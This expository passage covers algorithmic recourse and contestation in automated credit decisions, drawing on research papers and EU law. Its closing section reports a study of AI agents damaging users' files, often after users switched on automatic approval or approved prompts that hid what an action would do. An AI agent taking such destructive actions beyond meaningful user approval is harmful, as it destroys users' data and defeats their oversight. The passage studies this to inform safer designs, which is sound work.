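Suppose the lender decides never to suggest a rise of more than 1,000 euros or a wait of more than two years. People can then gain at most 4 points, so those who score below 4 have no recourse. For example, someone with the applicant's income and job but three missed payments scores 2 and has none. An inspector can work this out from the formula without seeing any applications.

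For a weighted sum with more features, the program of Ustun and colleagues either finds the easiest action or proves that none exists. In their experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second per person. A method that only tries likely changes cannot prove that no action exists, since it may have missed one that works. For more complex models, the researchers suggest approximating the model near the applicant with a weighted sum, as LIME does. This can find useful actions, but it cannot prove that a person has none.

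The proof is only as reliable as the limits set on what people can change. If the limits are tight, the program counts too many people as unable to change the model's decision. Under loose limits, a model can pass the test even if somebody would have to raise their income from 50,000 dollars to a million. Ustun and colleagues prefer loose limits and look for absurd demands in the scores for how hard the changes would be, which seems sensible as long as somebody reads the scores.

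A lender using a weighted sum can guarantee recourse to everyone if it uses only features that people can change, whatever their current values. But it may want to include fixed features, because they can improve predictions and applicants cannot manipulate them.

Ordinary choices in development also affect recourse. Ustun and colleagues trained models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, raising a penalty on complexity step by step. The penalty hardly affected accuracy on new cases. Every refused person had some way to gain approval when the penalty was small, but a growing number had none as it rose, because the models dropped features those people could have changed. Among those who still had recourse, the median change needed rose from 20 percentiles to 39. A simpler formula is easier to explain, but it can leave people less able to change the decision.

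The researchers traced the lack of recourse to one feature, which recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. They suggest recording only recent defaults instead, so that an old default eventually stops counting. In another experiment, they removed everyone under 35 from the training data to imitate lenders who have few records of young borrowers. To be approved, the median refused young adult then had to change some feature by at least 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on all ages. Both models approved the same share of applicants, so a lender watching only its approval rate would have missed the difference.

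### What else changes when someone acts

The search so far treats income and years in the job as if a person could adjust each one separately. Suppose the applicant follows the advice to earn 1,000 euros more and does so by changing employer. The count of years starts again:

Score = 2 × 4 + 0 − 2 × 1 = 6

The applicant has gained 2 points for income but lost 2 for changing jobs, so their score is the same as before. With a new employer, they would need a job that pays 2,000 euros more, or another two years of waiting. A 1,000-euro rise from their original employer would have been enough. The advice "Earn 1,000 euros more" is correct under the formula, but it leaves out the points the applicant could lose by changing jobs to get the higher income.

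Side effects can also help. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe someone with a salary of 75,000 dollars and 25,000 dollars in the bank. Their imaginary lender approves a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches 225,000. Changing one figure at a time, the person needs a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. But suppose people like them save 30% of their salary. A smaller rise, to 85,000, then also increases the balance. Causal recourse calculates the effect in three steps:

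1. Work out what the savings rule leaves unexplained for this person. 30% of 75,000 is 22,500, so the other 2,500 dollars in the bank came from something else.
2. Make the change, here a salary of 85,000.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it. The balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is just enough. The program replaces x + a in the original search with the figures the person would have after the action and all its consequences. This requires a structural causal model, a set of equations describing which facts depend on which others and how.

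Karimi and colleagues also tried this on 50 people whom a model had classed as credit risks, using German data. Advice that ignored causes took on average 39% more effort to follow than theirs with one type of model and 65% more with another. For one man, the ordinary method's advice was to wait six years, while the causal method's was to wait one year and borrow 800 dollars less. These differences depend on the equations, which the researchers fitted to the data after assuming what caused what. If those assumptions are wrong, the easier advice may fail.

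The applicant's new job is harder to handle because one action changes two recorded features at once. Karimi and colleagues mention this example but leave it for later work. For this lender, though, the calculation is easy because the lender's own definition makes the count restart, and an inspector can check that the program allows for this. The lender's files may not show whether a person who earns more will save more, since that depends on how people behave.

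Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, show that the extra income a refused loan applicant needs can depend on how their spending changes as they earn more. In their example, a lender requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit, and the applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. If their spending stays the same, they need 0.5 more income. If they spend half of any extra income, they need 1 more. If they spend all of it, no rise will be enough.

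More data cannot always show whether an action would change a particular person's outcome. Plečko and colleagues construct two causal models that produce identical data, whether researchers observe people or run experiments, yet the same action gets a particular person approved in one model and refused in the other. They also object that earlier work treats a person who reapplies as unchanged except for the action. A student who retakes an exam may have attended the tutor's office hours as advised, but may also have slept badly. In one worked example, someone who knew all the student's circumstances at the first attempt would put the chance of passing the second at 76%, while someone who knew only the first result and the missed office hours would put it at 50%.

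For this reason they want institutions to collect what they call recourse data, which records the same people before and after they act on advice. The lender could start with its best guess about causes, then compare the scores it predicted with those people had when they reapplied. It would learn only about people it had refused, and mostly those with the energy to try again.

### Advice that goes out of date

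Someone who waits two years before reapplying for a loan may find that the lender now makes decisions differently because it has retrained its model, moved the threshold or run short of money.

When the number of places is fixed, people can follow the advice and still be refused, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the lender can fund 40 of every 100 applicants, and 40 people score at least 8. If 20 of the refused follow their letters and reach exactly 8, the lender has 60 qualifying applicants for 40 loans, so it must raise the threshold or draw lots. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) gives an example in which candidates all raise their scores to about 0.51, as advised, but one still doesn't get a place, partly because a stronger newcomer has applied.

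Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, simulated such contests with four real datasets and two artificial ones. People advised to aim for the original threshold put in effort but had barely better chances than those who did nothing. Higher targets worked better but took a lot of effort. In one test on Californian income data, Jabbari raised the limit on each person's effort from 0.25 units to 1.5. The share of refused people who then got a place rose from 9.6% to 51.4%, while the average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. Setting one target for everybody achieved about the same share with an average effort of 0.61, so much of the extra effort was unnecessary.

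When places are limited, every refused person who later succeeds displaces someone else, so the lender has to decide whom to encourage. Jabbari's program chose whom to advise by balancing total effort against total success, and its goal did not require equal treatment. In a test on American census data, it advised 84% of the men and 67% of the women who could have reached the original threshold. The men's acceptance rate rose by 23 percentage points and the women's by 11.

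A lender that approves everyone above a fixed score avoids the contest, but it will still retrain its model from time to time. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, tested whether advice tailored to one model would satisfy others from the same Rashomon set, a group of models that predict about equally well. Both ordinary counterfactual advice and the causal kind often failed, so an applicant could follow all the advice and still not get the loan.

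The lender can deal with much of this by promising in the letter that anyone who reaches the listed figures within two years will get the loan under the old formula, whatever has changed since. An inspector can read that promise and check that the software keeps old versions of the model. But the promise costs the lender money if people can reach the figures without becoming more likely to repay. König and colleagues call such a guarantee a binding commitment to misclassify people.

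### Raising the score without becoming a better borrower

The applicant might persuade their employer to pay part of the annual bonus in the month of the application. The recorded income would then be 4,000 euros and the score 8, although the applicant would earn no more over the year. Researchers call this gaming. An action counts as improvement if it changes the outcome the model predicts, in this case repayment.

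König and colleagues (2022) give the example of a hospital that admits visitors only if a model rates them unlikely to have Covid. A visitor with a cough can take cough drops, which lowers the predicted risk but not the real one, or get vaccinated, which lowers both. A program that looks for the easiest way to get a visitor admitted will recommend the cough drops. The researchers' method therefore looks instead for the easiest action after which the real outcome will be good with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

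The person also wants to be accepted, of course. If the model predicts accurately after people have acted, the chance of acceptance is at least

(γ − t) / (1 − t)

where γ is the chosen probability of a good outcome and t is the model's threshold. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this comes to 0.9. The letter could then honestly tell the applicant that at least nine in ten people like them who take this step will get the loan.

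König and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated populations, because the real effect of each action can be known only in a simulation. In three of them, gaming was possible and took little effort, and ordinary counterfactual advice and causal recourse improved the real outcome for almost nobody. When the task was to predict programming skill, both methods recommended that applicants add activity to their profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. The new method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience. Its advice was harder to follow, but remained valid far more often when the researchers replaced the model.

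Gaming becomes more damaging when many people do it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when rejected applicants act on the advice they were given and the institution then retrains its model on data that include them. If thousands of applicants inflate their GitHub activity, it stops predicting skill and the new model gives it no weight, so the advice no longer helps. In a test based on college admissions data, the acceptance rate of people who had followed ordinary counterfactual or causal advice fell by nearly 80% after retraining, but it did not fall for those who had followed improvement-focused advice. The researchers had made gaming easier than improving in this test, so the figure illustrates a bad case rather than a typical one. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes the same cycle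 from the institution's side, where models become less accurate, the institution keeps redesigning them, and applicants face requirements that keep changing.

Even advice to get a degree can lead a retrained model to reject the people who follow it. In an example that König and colleagues constructed for the 2025 paper, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, so a model with a 50% threshold accepts them all. The people it rejects have no degree and tend to lack the ability to work independently, which the model cannot observe. If they all get degrees, only 18% of them will be qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the retraining data, only about 43% of degree-holders are qualified, and the new model rejects all degree-holders. In the researchers' simulations, however, improvement-focused advice rarely changed the pattern in the data and never in a way that hurt applicants.

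Using the method also requires knowing what causes the outcome. Years in a job may predict repayment because a steady job helps people repay, or because cautious people stay in their jobs and repay their debts. If caution explains the pattern, two more years with the same employer will not make the applicant a better borrower. The formula would be equally accurate in both cases, so the lender cannot tell from its accuracy which advice is honest. König and colleagues admit that full causal models are rarely available, and conclude that institutions should recommend only actions that improve a person's qualification. A lender following this rule would probably recommend fewer changes than its formula allows.

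They say that gaming a model may be justified if the model does something morally questionable. For example, an applicant might feel justified in gaming a model that lowers their score because they changed jobs to care for a parent.

### Planning a life around a decision

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) summarises a philosophical argument for recourse that Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano gave in 2020. People pursue goals that take years, and most of these goals depend on other goals. A loan applicant may want the loan for a car, the car for a job in the next town, and the job to support a family. To plan such a sequence, people need institutions that behave regularly, that they can understand, and whose unfavourable decisions they can get reversed. A refusal without recourse blocks the loan and everything the loan was for. Recourse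 lets the applicant reach the goal through their own efforts instead of by luck.

This argument connects recourse to autonomy more directly than most explanations do. It also sets a high standard, because people can only plan around advice that will still hold once they have carried it out. The expiry date and the promise to honour old advice are therefore essential to the value of recourse. Without them, a letter telling an applicant to "earn 1,000 euros more" is at best a hint.

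Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, whose argument Huang and Grote also summarise, start instead from capabilities, the real options people have to do and be what they value. On this view, a single recommendation is rarely enough. People differ in how much time and money they can spend, so a lender should offer options that require different amounts of each. The applicant's three routes do fairly well by this standard, but all three are useless to someone with a fixed salary and a temporary contract.

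One objection is that recourse makes the refused person do the work, such as staying with an employer for two more years or finding a better-paid job, while the lender does little more than send a letter. The burden also falls unevenly, as the 66 percentiles for young adults show. If the advice fails, only the applicant loses anything. The lender may also use its advice to steer people towards what suits the business, and König and colleagues (2025) warn that this can conflict with applicants' own goals. Staying with the same employer, for example, makes someone easier to score but may be bad for their career.

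The other objection is that recourse assumes the refusal was right. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that someone who seeks recourse accepts that they would not have repaid the loan. The advice is then meant to change both the decision and whether they would repay. An applicant whose missed payment was a billing error has no reason to accept the refusal and needs a way to challenge it. Recourse can also make a poor rule look reasonable. A lender that penalises every change of employer can say that all its applicants have a route to approval, without anyone asking whether the penalty makes sense.

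Both objections are strong against a lender that only sends letters, but weaker against one that also uses recourse to examine its own formula. When Ustun and colleagues found people with no way to gain approval, they proposed using a different feature in the formula, which required nothing of the applicants. The lender could set a limit in advance, for instance that no more than 5% of refused applicants may lack a realistic route to approval, and change the formula if an audit finds more. This would shift part of the burden from the applicants to the lender.

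### Asking people what they can do

All these calculations depend on costs and limits, and so far the researcher or the lender has chosen them. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) argues that general rules, such as never advising anyone to become younger, do not ensure that advice is feasible for a particular person. It distinguishes hard individual constraints from soft ones. In the loan example, a hard constraint might be "I cannot change employer before June", and the program would discard every action that breaks it. A soft constraint might be "I would rather not work longer hours", and the program would give actions that require longer hours a higher cost.

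The lender could ask applicants which features they can change and within what limits, then recalculate their options at once. An inspector can enter a few test cases to confirm that the program stays within these limits. Some applicants' limits will leave them with no options, and the page should show this clearly rather than relax a limit without telling them.

It is less clear whether people would describe their costs well. None of the experiments by Ustun, Karimi, König, Jabbari and their colleagues involved refused applicants, and the researchers chose the formula for "cost" themselves. Someone may underestimate how long it takes to find a better job, or rule out asking for a rise because they have never tried. To learn whether the interface helps, the lender would have to give some refused applicants the standard list and others the adjustable one, then compare how many in each group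 act on the advice, what it costs them, and how many get the loan when they reapply.

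## Letting people challenge a decision

The refused applicant asks to see the credit file behind the decision and finds that the missed payment belongs to somebody else with the same name. Without that missed payment, the score is 6 + 2 − 0 = 8, which is enough for the loan. The lender had advised the applicant to earn 1,000 euros more or stay in the job for two more years, but the applicant already qualified under the lender's formula. The applicant needs contestation, which means challenging a decision as wrong and asking the lender to reverse it.

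Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which concerns the next decision, from contestation, which concerns the last one. They think a lender loses little by telling people how to qualify next time, but may lose trust or face a claim for damages if it admits an error, so it has some reason to keep its errors hard to find. The two also require different information, because a challenge is often about features that are no use for recourse, such as age or ethnic origin.

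### What makes a decision wrong

To reverse a decision because it was wrong, people need a standard of correctness. Freiesleben and colleagues take theirs from the decision maker's own aims. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and it accepts a certain risk of being mistaken. This gives two standards, which they compare with what the lender actually does:

- **Normatively correct:** approve if this applicant would in fact repay.
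- **Epistemically correct:** approve if p(x) > τ.
- **Actual decision:** approve if p̂(x̃) > τ.

x stands for the applicant's true figures, and p(x) for the actual share of people with those figures who repay. The threshold τ is the lowest chance of repayment the lender accepts. The lender knows neither x nor p exactly, so it uses the recorded figures x̃ and the model's estimate p̂.

Suppose the lender requires a chance of repayment above 80%, and 85% of people with the applicant's true figures repay. Approval is then epistemically correct. If the applicant later loses their job and defaults, the approval was normatively incorrect, even though the lender followed its own rule. A refusal based on a payment missed by someone else with the same name is epistemically incorrect, whatever happens later.

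Freiesleben and colleagues chose these standards partly because most disputes never reach a court, and it is easier to persuade a lender that it has misapplied its own rule than that the rule is bad. But a decision can be correct by these definitions and still be objectionable. If the lender's model predicts which customers will be profitable, refusing a reliable borrower who would never pay a late fee counts as correct. The researchers accept that people may also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but leave those grounds to others.

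### Why an explanation is seldom enough

Many writers on law and ethics expect explanations to let people contest decisions. A person would compare the explanation with common sense and object where the two conflict. Freiesleben and colleagues tried this with a decision tree trained on German credit records. One applicant was refused a loan of 1,344 but would have got one of 1,382. This looks absurd, because asking for more should not help and such a small difference should hardly matter.

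However, the comparison proves only that the model is wrong about at least one of the two amounts. Perhaps it should have approved 1,344, or perhaps it should also have refused 1,382, in which case the applicant has no complaint. The tree was also easy to find fault with. The researchers had let it grow without limit, and it was right in 68% of test cases, slightly less than the roughly 70% it would have achieved by always predicting good credit.

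They prove the point more generally with an artificial example. Each person has a single feature x between 0 and 1, the real chance of repayment equals x, and the lender should approve people from 0.5 upwards. A faulty model instead approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. Three kinds of explanation then mislead in different ways:

- **Counterfactuals:** the model refuses a person at 0.2 and approves a very similar person just above 0.25. One of these decisions must be wrong, but it is the approval.
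- **LIME:** around 0.6, the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the real chance of repayment goes up. LIME would reveal this. The estimates nearby are indeed wrong, for example 0.9 instead of 0.55 at x = 0.55, yet every decision between 0.5 and 0.7 is right.
- **Anchors:** this method finds conditions that settle the model's decision almost regardless of the other features. Here it reports that anyone between 0.25 and 0.75 gets approval. That conflicts with the correct rule that people below 0.5 should not, but the conflict does not affect someone at 0.55.

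In each case the explanation reveals an error on inputs similar to the person's, and most models make some errors. Common sense was also right in these cases, but it can be wrong. A very high income may come from volatile self-employment, and two nearly identical applicants may deserve different answers if one is 17 and the other 18.

The argument about anchors is less damaging than it appears, because an applicant doesn't need an anchor to challenge a refusal that breaks a correct rule. If people with certain figures should get the loan under that rule, and the applicant has those figures, the refusal is wrong.

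A counterfactual can also be decisive when it conflicts with a fact the person knows, rather than with an intuition. "With no missed payments, you would have got the loan" is enough for our applicant, who knows they have missed none. Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because of a buyer's debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her which ratio would have been low enough, she could work out that hers already was. But an explanation program cannot detect which figure is wrong. It might just as well have told our applicant to earn 1,000 euros more, which would not have revealed the error. Huang and Grote conclude that it is easier and more reliable to show people their records and ask whether they are right.

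### Correcting the record

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: wrong feature values, disagreement among equally good models, and relevant facts that the model never received.

A decision is simplest to challenge when a feature value is wrong. The applicant has to prove the true value and show that the model decides differently with it. The lender could then defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. These errors arise when somebody mistypes an entry, a file goes out of date or, as here, a records search finds another person with the same name.

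People need to be able to run the model to show that the decision changes. Freiesleben and colleagues propose what-if access, which lets a person enter a limited number of alternative inputs and see the outputs. With the lender's formula, the applicant could do the sum on paper. With the complex model described earlier, removing the missed payment raised the score only to 7, so that applicant would have a right to a correct file but no claim to the loan.

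Proving the true figure can be harder than running the model, because an applicant won't have receipts for payments they never owed. The lender can help by showing where each figure came from, including the account number and date of birth attached to a missed payment, so that the applicant can point to a mismatch.

### When seventy models refuse and thirty approve

Now suppose every figure in the applicant's file is right. The lender's model is one of a group that predict about equally well, called a Rashomon set. These models differ in choices the lender had no firm reason to make one way or the other, such as the random numbers that training starts from. The lender trains 100 of them and runs the applicant's file through each. Seventy output a refusal and thirty an approval. Researchers call such disagreement predictive multiplicity.

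If refusing is epistemically correct, the 30 approving models are wrong about this applicant. If approving is correct, the 70 refusing models are wrong. Nobody knows which is the case, but at least 30 of the 100 are wrong either way. By picking one at random, the lender ran a risk of at least 30% of deciding incorrectly:

θ = min(share refusing, share approving) = min(0.70, 0.30) = 0.30

Freiesleben and colleagues prove this bound under certain conditions, and an estimate from 100 models needs a fair sample as well:

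- The applicant's recorded figures are true.
- The lender's model is in effect a random draw from the equally good ones, and the lender has no good reason to think it better than the others.
- Whoever assembled the 100 models drew them at random from the plausible, well-performing ones, without looking at this applicant's figures.

A lender could break the last condition quite easily, by comparing its model only with near-copies that are bound to agree.

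The 30% describes the risk of picking a model at random before anyone knows what it will decide, not the chance that this particular refusal is wrong. If refusing was correct, the lender happened to pick one of the 70 models that got it right. To work out the chance that this refusal is wrong, someone would also need to know how likely people with these figures are to deserve approval, which is what the models disagree about. A split of 70 to 30 therefore seems a good reason to review the decision carefully, but a weak reason to reverse it without further evidence.

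Agreement between models proves even less, because they may share a fault. If all 100 models refuse, the bound is zero, but every one of them would have counted the namesake's missed payment against our applicant. Comparing only a few models also understates disagreement. If half of all equally good models would approve someone, the true bound is 50%. A lender that compares only two will find that they disagree half the time (an estimate of 50%) and agree the other half (0%), so its estimate will average 25%.

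Models disagree for two reasons, which call for different responses. The estimates may all lie close to the threshold, say between 78% and 82%. The applicant is then a borderline case, and any threshold will produce some of those. Or the estimates may range from 40% to 95%, which suggests that the lender's data contain little about people like this applicant. A loan officer should then ask for more information before deciding. An applicant whose letter reported only "30 of 100 models would have approved you" could not tell which reason applied.

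### Facts the model never had

The freelance translator whose eight years of work count as 0 has a different complaint, which is that the decision ignores relevant evidence. The entry is correct under the lender's definition, and a hundred models trained on that definition might all refuse the application. But the translator's steady invoices are what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, a fact outside the model's features that would change the decision if the lender took it into account. In their example, a professor accuses a student of cheating, and the student produces handwritten notes and a version history of the essay.

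They defend such evidence with an old principle from the philosophy of science, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. They also prove that a decision maker who uses additional features will on average make no more normatively incorrect decisions than one who does not. The proof assumes that both decision makers predict as well as possible from the features they use. A loan officer reading a folder of invoices does not meet that standard, and may be swayed by a well-written cover letter. Applicants will also send only the documents that help them, and a reviewer has to allow for that.

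The lender has no model for calculating how much eight years of invoices should add to a score, so the applicant has to argue that the new fact matters. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to be a negotiation, and think decision makers should be most willing to listen when their model predicts poorly or its prediction for the person is uncertain.

Counterfactuals can help people choose what to send when they challenge a decision. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital whose model predicts chronic fatigue for a patient called Yaojun. The explanation is that he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern probably does not apply to him. He can use the counterfactual to see which pattern to challenge, but only if he knows about iron, anaemia and his own illness, which Huang and Grote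 admit is a lot to ask.

### When the reason itself is the complaint

Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. Huang and Grote ask only for enough to show a serious possibility of error, so that a review has to start. This explains part of the difference between the two papers. The applicant who would have got a loan by asking for 38 more could reasonably demand a review on that basis, though not the loan itself.

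The papers also cover different complaints. Huang and Grote include discrimination, where a counterfactual may be enough by itself. In their example, a program rejects a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience, and would also have been hired if he were white. An employer that chose the explanation would probably mention the experience. Kenji should be entitled to rely on the counterfactual about race, even if a program that selects explanations by "smallest change" would never pick it. He does not have to prove that the model predicted his performance badly.

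Being able to test the system with different inputs would have helped parents in the Dutch benefits scandal. They could have changed the nationality entry and seen the risk score change, without relying on what the tax administration told the regulator.

One query may not be enough, because a model can discriminate on a combination of features. It might treat white women and black men like everyone else and still favour white men. With two yes-or-no features, a person has to test changing each one alone and both together, which makes three changes. With ten features, there are 1,023. A lender could not put them all in a letter, so Huang and Grote suggest that the person affected should choose which ones to test.

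*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for people to contest the weights themselves. It represents a decision as a network of arguments for and against it, and a program calculates how the weights would have to change to reach the result the user wants. For example, if a film recommender rates a film too highly because it likes the cast, the user can reduce the importance of acting. This suits films, where the user's taste is the standard. In the loan example, the same method would show that the applicant reaches 8 if the weight for income rises from 2 to about 2.67. Every refused applicant could find some set of weights that favours them, so the calculation is not evidence of an error. It could still help a group of applicants argue that the lender weighs missed payments too heavily for everybody.

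### The parts of a working appeal

Huang and Grote quote a framework for contestable AI by the design researcher Kars Alfrink and colleagues. It defines contestability broadly, as protection against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decisions, secured by ensuring that people can get a human to intervene. On that definition, asking whether the lender should use the model at all is also contestation. Huang and Grote prefer to keep that question separate, because an applicant and a regulator need different information.

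For the applicant's own case, the lender would need at least these parts:

| Part | In the loan example | What an inspector can check before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The letter states that a program made the decision and how to challenge it | The letter template |
| Data used | A page lists the three figures and where each came from | Whether the page matches what the program receives |
| What-if queries | The applicant can try ten sets of figures | Whether the answers match those of the model in use |
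| New evidence | The applicant can send invoices or a correction from the credit bureau | Whether a test document reaches the reviewer |
| Reviewer | An officer who did not handle the case can approve the loan against the score | Staff rules, and whether the software accepts the reversal |
| Deadline | The lender answers within 14 days | What the software does on day 15 |

The last row matters because, if nothing happens on day 15, meeting the deadline depends entirely on the staff. If the case automatically goes to a manager, or the loan counts as approved, the lender has built some of the pressure to meet the deadline into the system.

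Someone can work out all the lender's weights from the scores returned by four queries, by entering one set of figures and then changing each of the three in turn. This doesn't harm the lender if it publishes its formula anyway, but many companies treat their models as trade secrets, and Huang and Grote add that people may be able to extract sensitive information about others. They therefore accept a limit on queries, though a lower limit makes an applicant less likely to find the fault. Showing only "approve" or "refuse" would reveal less about the model but make the queries less useful.

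People who get only ten queries have to choose them well. Huang and Grote mention that they could test their most plausible suspicions first or spread the queries across different kinds of features. They also suggest giving people a case worker who knows the model, the law and earlier disputes, much as a doctor knows which questions to ask about a headache. A case worker would help people who do not know which of their circumstances matter, but would cost far more than a web page.

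A successful appeal should also lead to fixes beyond the individual case. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) asks for an impartial second look with published timelines, access for reviewers, and remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule. If the credit bureau matches records by name alone, our applicant is probably not the only person affected. The lender should report the fault to the bureau and check its own refusals for other people with common names.

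None of these proposals includes a trial on refused applicants. The lender could run one before launch by giving volunteers realistic files, some with a planted error, and counting how many people find the error with the data page alone, with ten queries, and with a case worker.

### The rights people have in Europe

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software takes alone and that affect a person legally or in a similarly serious way. A lender may still automate such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or the applicant has explicitly consented. It must then let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The regulation does not specify what a successful challenge requires.

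Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made these rights more useful. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that sells scores to banks. On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Without that ruling, a bureau could say that it only supplied a number, while the bank said that its staff took the decision. In the second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a customer had been refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complicated formula is not enough, and a company that pleads trade secrecy must let a court or regulator weigh the interests on both sides.

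The Court also suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Freiesleben and colleagues consider inadequate for contesting a decision. In their more generous reading of the GDPR, the right to give one's point of view covers new evidence, and the right to an explanation arguably covers what-if access and the extent of disagreement among equally good models. Their reading fits the purpose of the law, but neither judgment requires a lender to train 100 models.

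Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final decision, so it applies to cases that Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover. The organisation using the system has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 gives no right to have the decision reversed. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

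The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment published on 24 July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), the standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

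The amendment did not postpone Article 86, going by the list in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so the article appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed until December 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that none of its systems is high-risk yet, and our applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR.

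A separate proposal would amend the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position. Article 22 stays as it is until the member states and the Parliament agree.

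### Reviewers who say yes, and people who ask

A lender can build every part in the table and still never reverse a decision. The reviewer may have ten minutes per case, or a manager who counts bad approvals but not wrongful refusals. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 real disputes and found that organisations often resisted. Some denied responsibility or played down the harm, while others restricted people's ability to complain, made small concessions or delayed. Success was often partial or reversible. British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had graded their A-level exams, but the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which had no offices or assets in the EU for regulators to reach, did not comply with European data protection fines.

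The researchers chose well-documented disputes in which people made specific demands, so the 43 cases cannot show how often challenges succeed. The cases also leave out everyone who never complained. To appeal, people need to suspect an error and have the time, confidence and good command of the language to challenge it.

A lender's own statistics can hide the same problem. Suppose two lenders each refuse 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and every wrong refusal that reaches a reviewer gets reversed:

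| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 20 | 200 |
| Reversals | 16 | 60 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 80% | 30% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 84 | 40 |

Lender A leaves more than twice as many errors in place because hardly anyone appeals, even though it looks more generous. A low success rate of appeals is just as ambiguous, since it may mean that the refusals were sound or that the reviewers approve of everything the model does.

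Each lender could find out by having independent reviewers examine 100 randomly chosen refusals that nobody appealed. The reviewers would find about nine errors at Lender A and five at Lender B. To test the reviewers, a lender could add a few appeals in which it knows the refusal was wrong, such as one with a namesake's missed payment on file, and count how many they approve. A lender that cannot afford these reviewers and checks should probably not automate its refusals. Freiesleben and colleagues raise a similar doubt about decision makers who cannot support challenges to their decisions.

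## Giving people control over what the system does

A successful appeal may come too late for an applicant who needed the loan to buy a car by Monday. People can also have a say earlier, before a program uses their data or while it is making a decision. An applicant might keep their bank records private, ask for a loan officer instead of the program, or stop software that has begun to act for them. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) counts consent and human control as parts of respect for human autonomy. Designers can add such controls fairly easily, but it is harder to make sure that people think for themselves when they use them.

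### Consent, defaults and asking for a person

Suppose the lender asks for permission to read a year of the applicant's bank transactions. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if it is free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. An inspector can read the screens to check whether the request states what the lender will read and why. The inspector can also withdraw consent from a test account and check whether the program stops reading. The inspector cannot tell from the screens whether consent is free, because that depends on what happens to applicants who refuse. Applicants have little choice if the lender turns away everyone who refuses. The lender could instead score those applicants with the three-feature formula, which needs no bank transactions.

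The default is the setting that applies to people who do nothing. Suppose that of 1,000 applicants, 200 want to share their transactions, 100 do not, and 700 never open the settings page. The lender reads 900 accounts if sharing is on by default, but only 200 if it is off. The applicants and their options are the same in both cases, so the lender can't cite the 900 as evidence of what people want. The GDPR does not accept silence or a pre-ticked box as consent. Where the law leaves the default to the designer, it seems sensible to pick the one that people can undo most completely. Here that is off, because applicants can switch sharing on later but can't undo the lender's access to transactions it has already read.

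The lender could also let applicants choose a human decision from the start, for example with one button for an answer from the program today and another for an answer from a loan officer within a week. An inspector can confirm that both buttons work. But if the officer takes two months, or copies the program's score, the applicant has no real alternative. The lender would have to record waiting times and compare the officers' decisions with the scores to find out whether this happens.

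### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software. Our applicant might tell an agent to find a loan and apply for it. The agent could then compare offers, send payslips to ten lenders and sign a contract. Designers usually give the user control by making the agent ask for approval before certain actions. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from programmers, who have used agents heavily.

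*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. People seldom report cases where nothing goes wrong, so these figures cannot show how often approval prevents damage.

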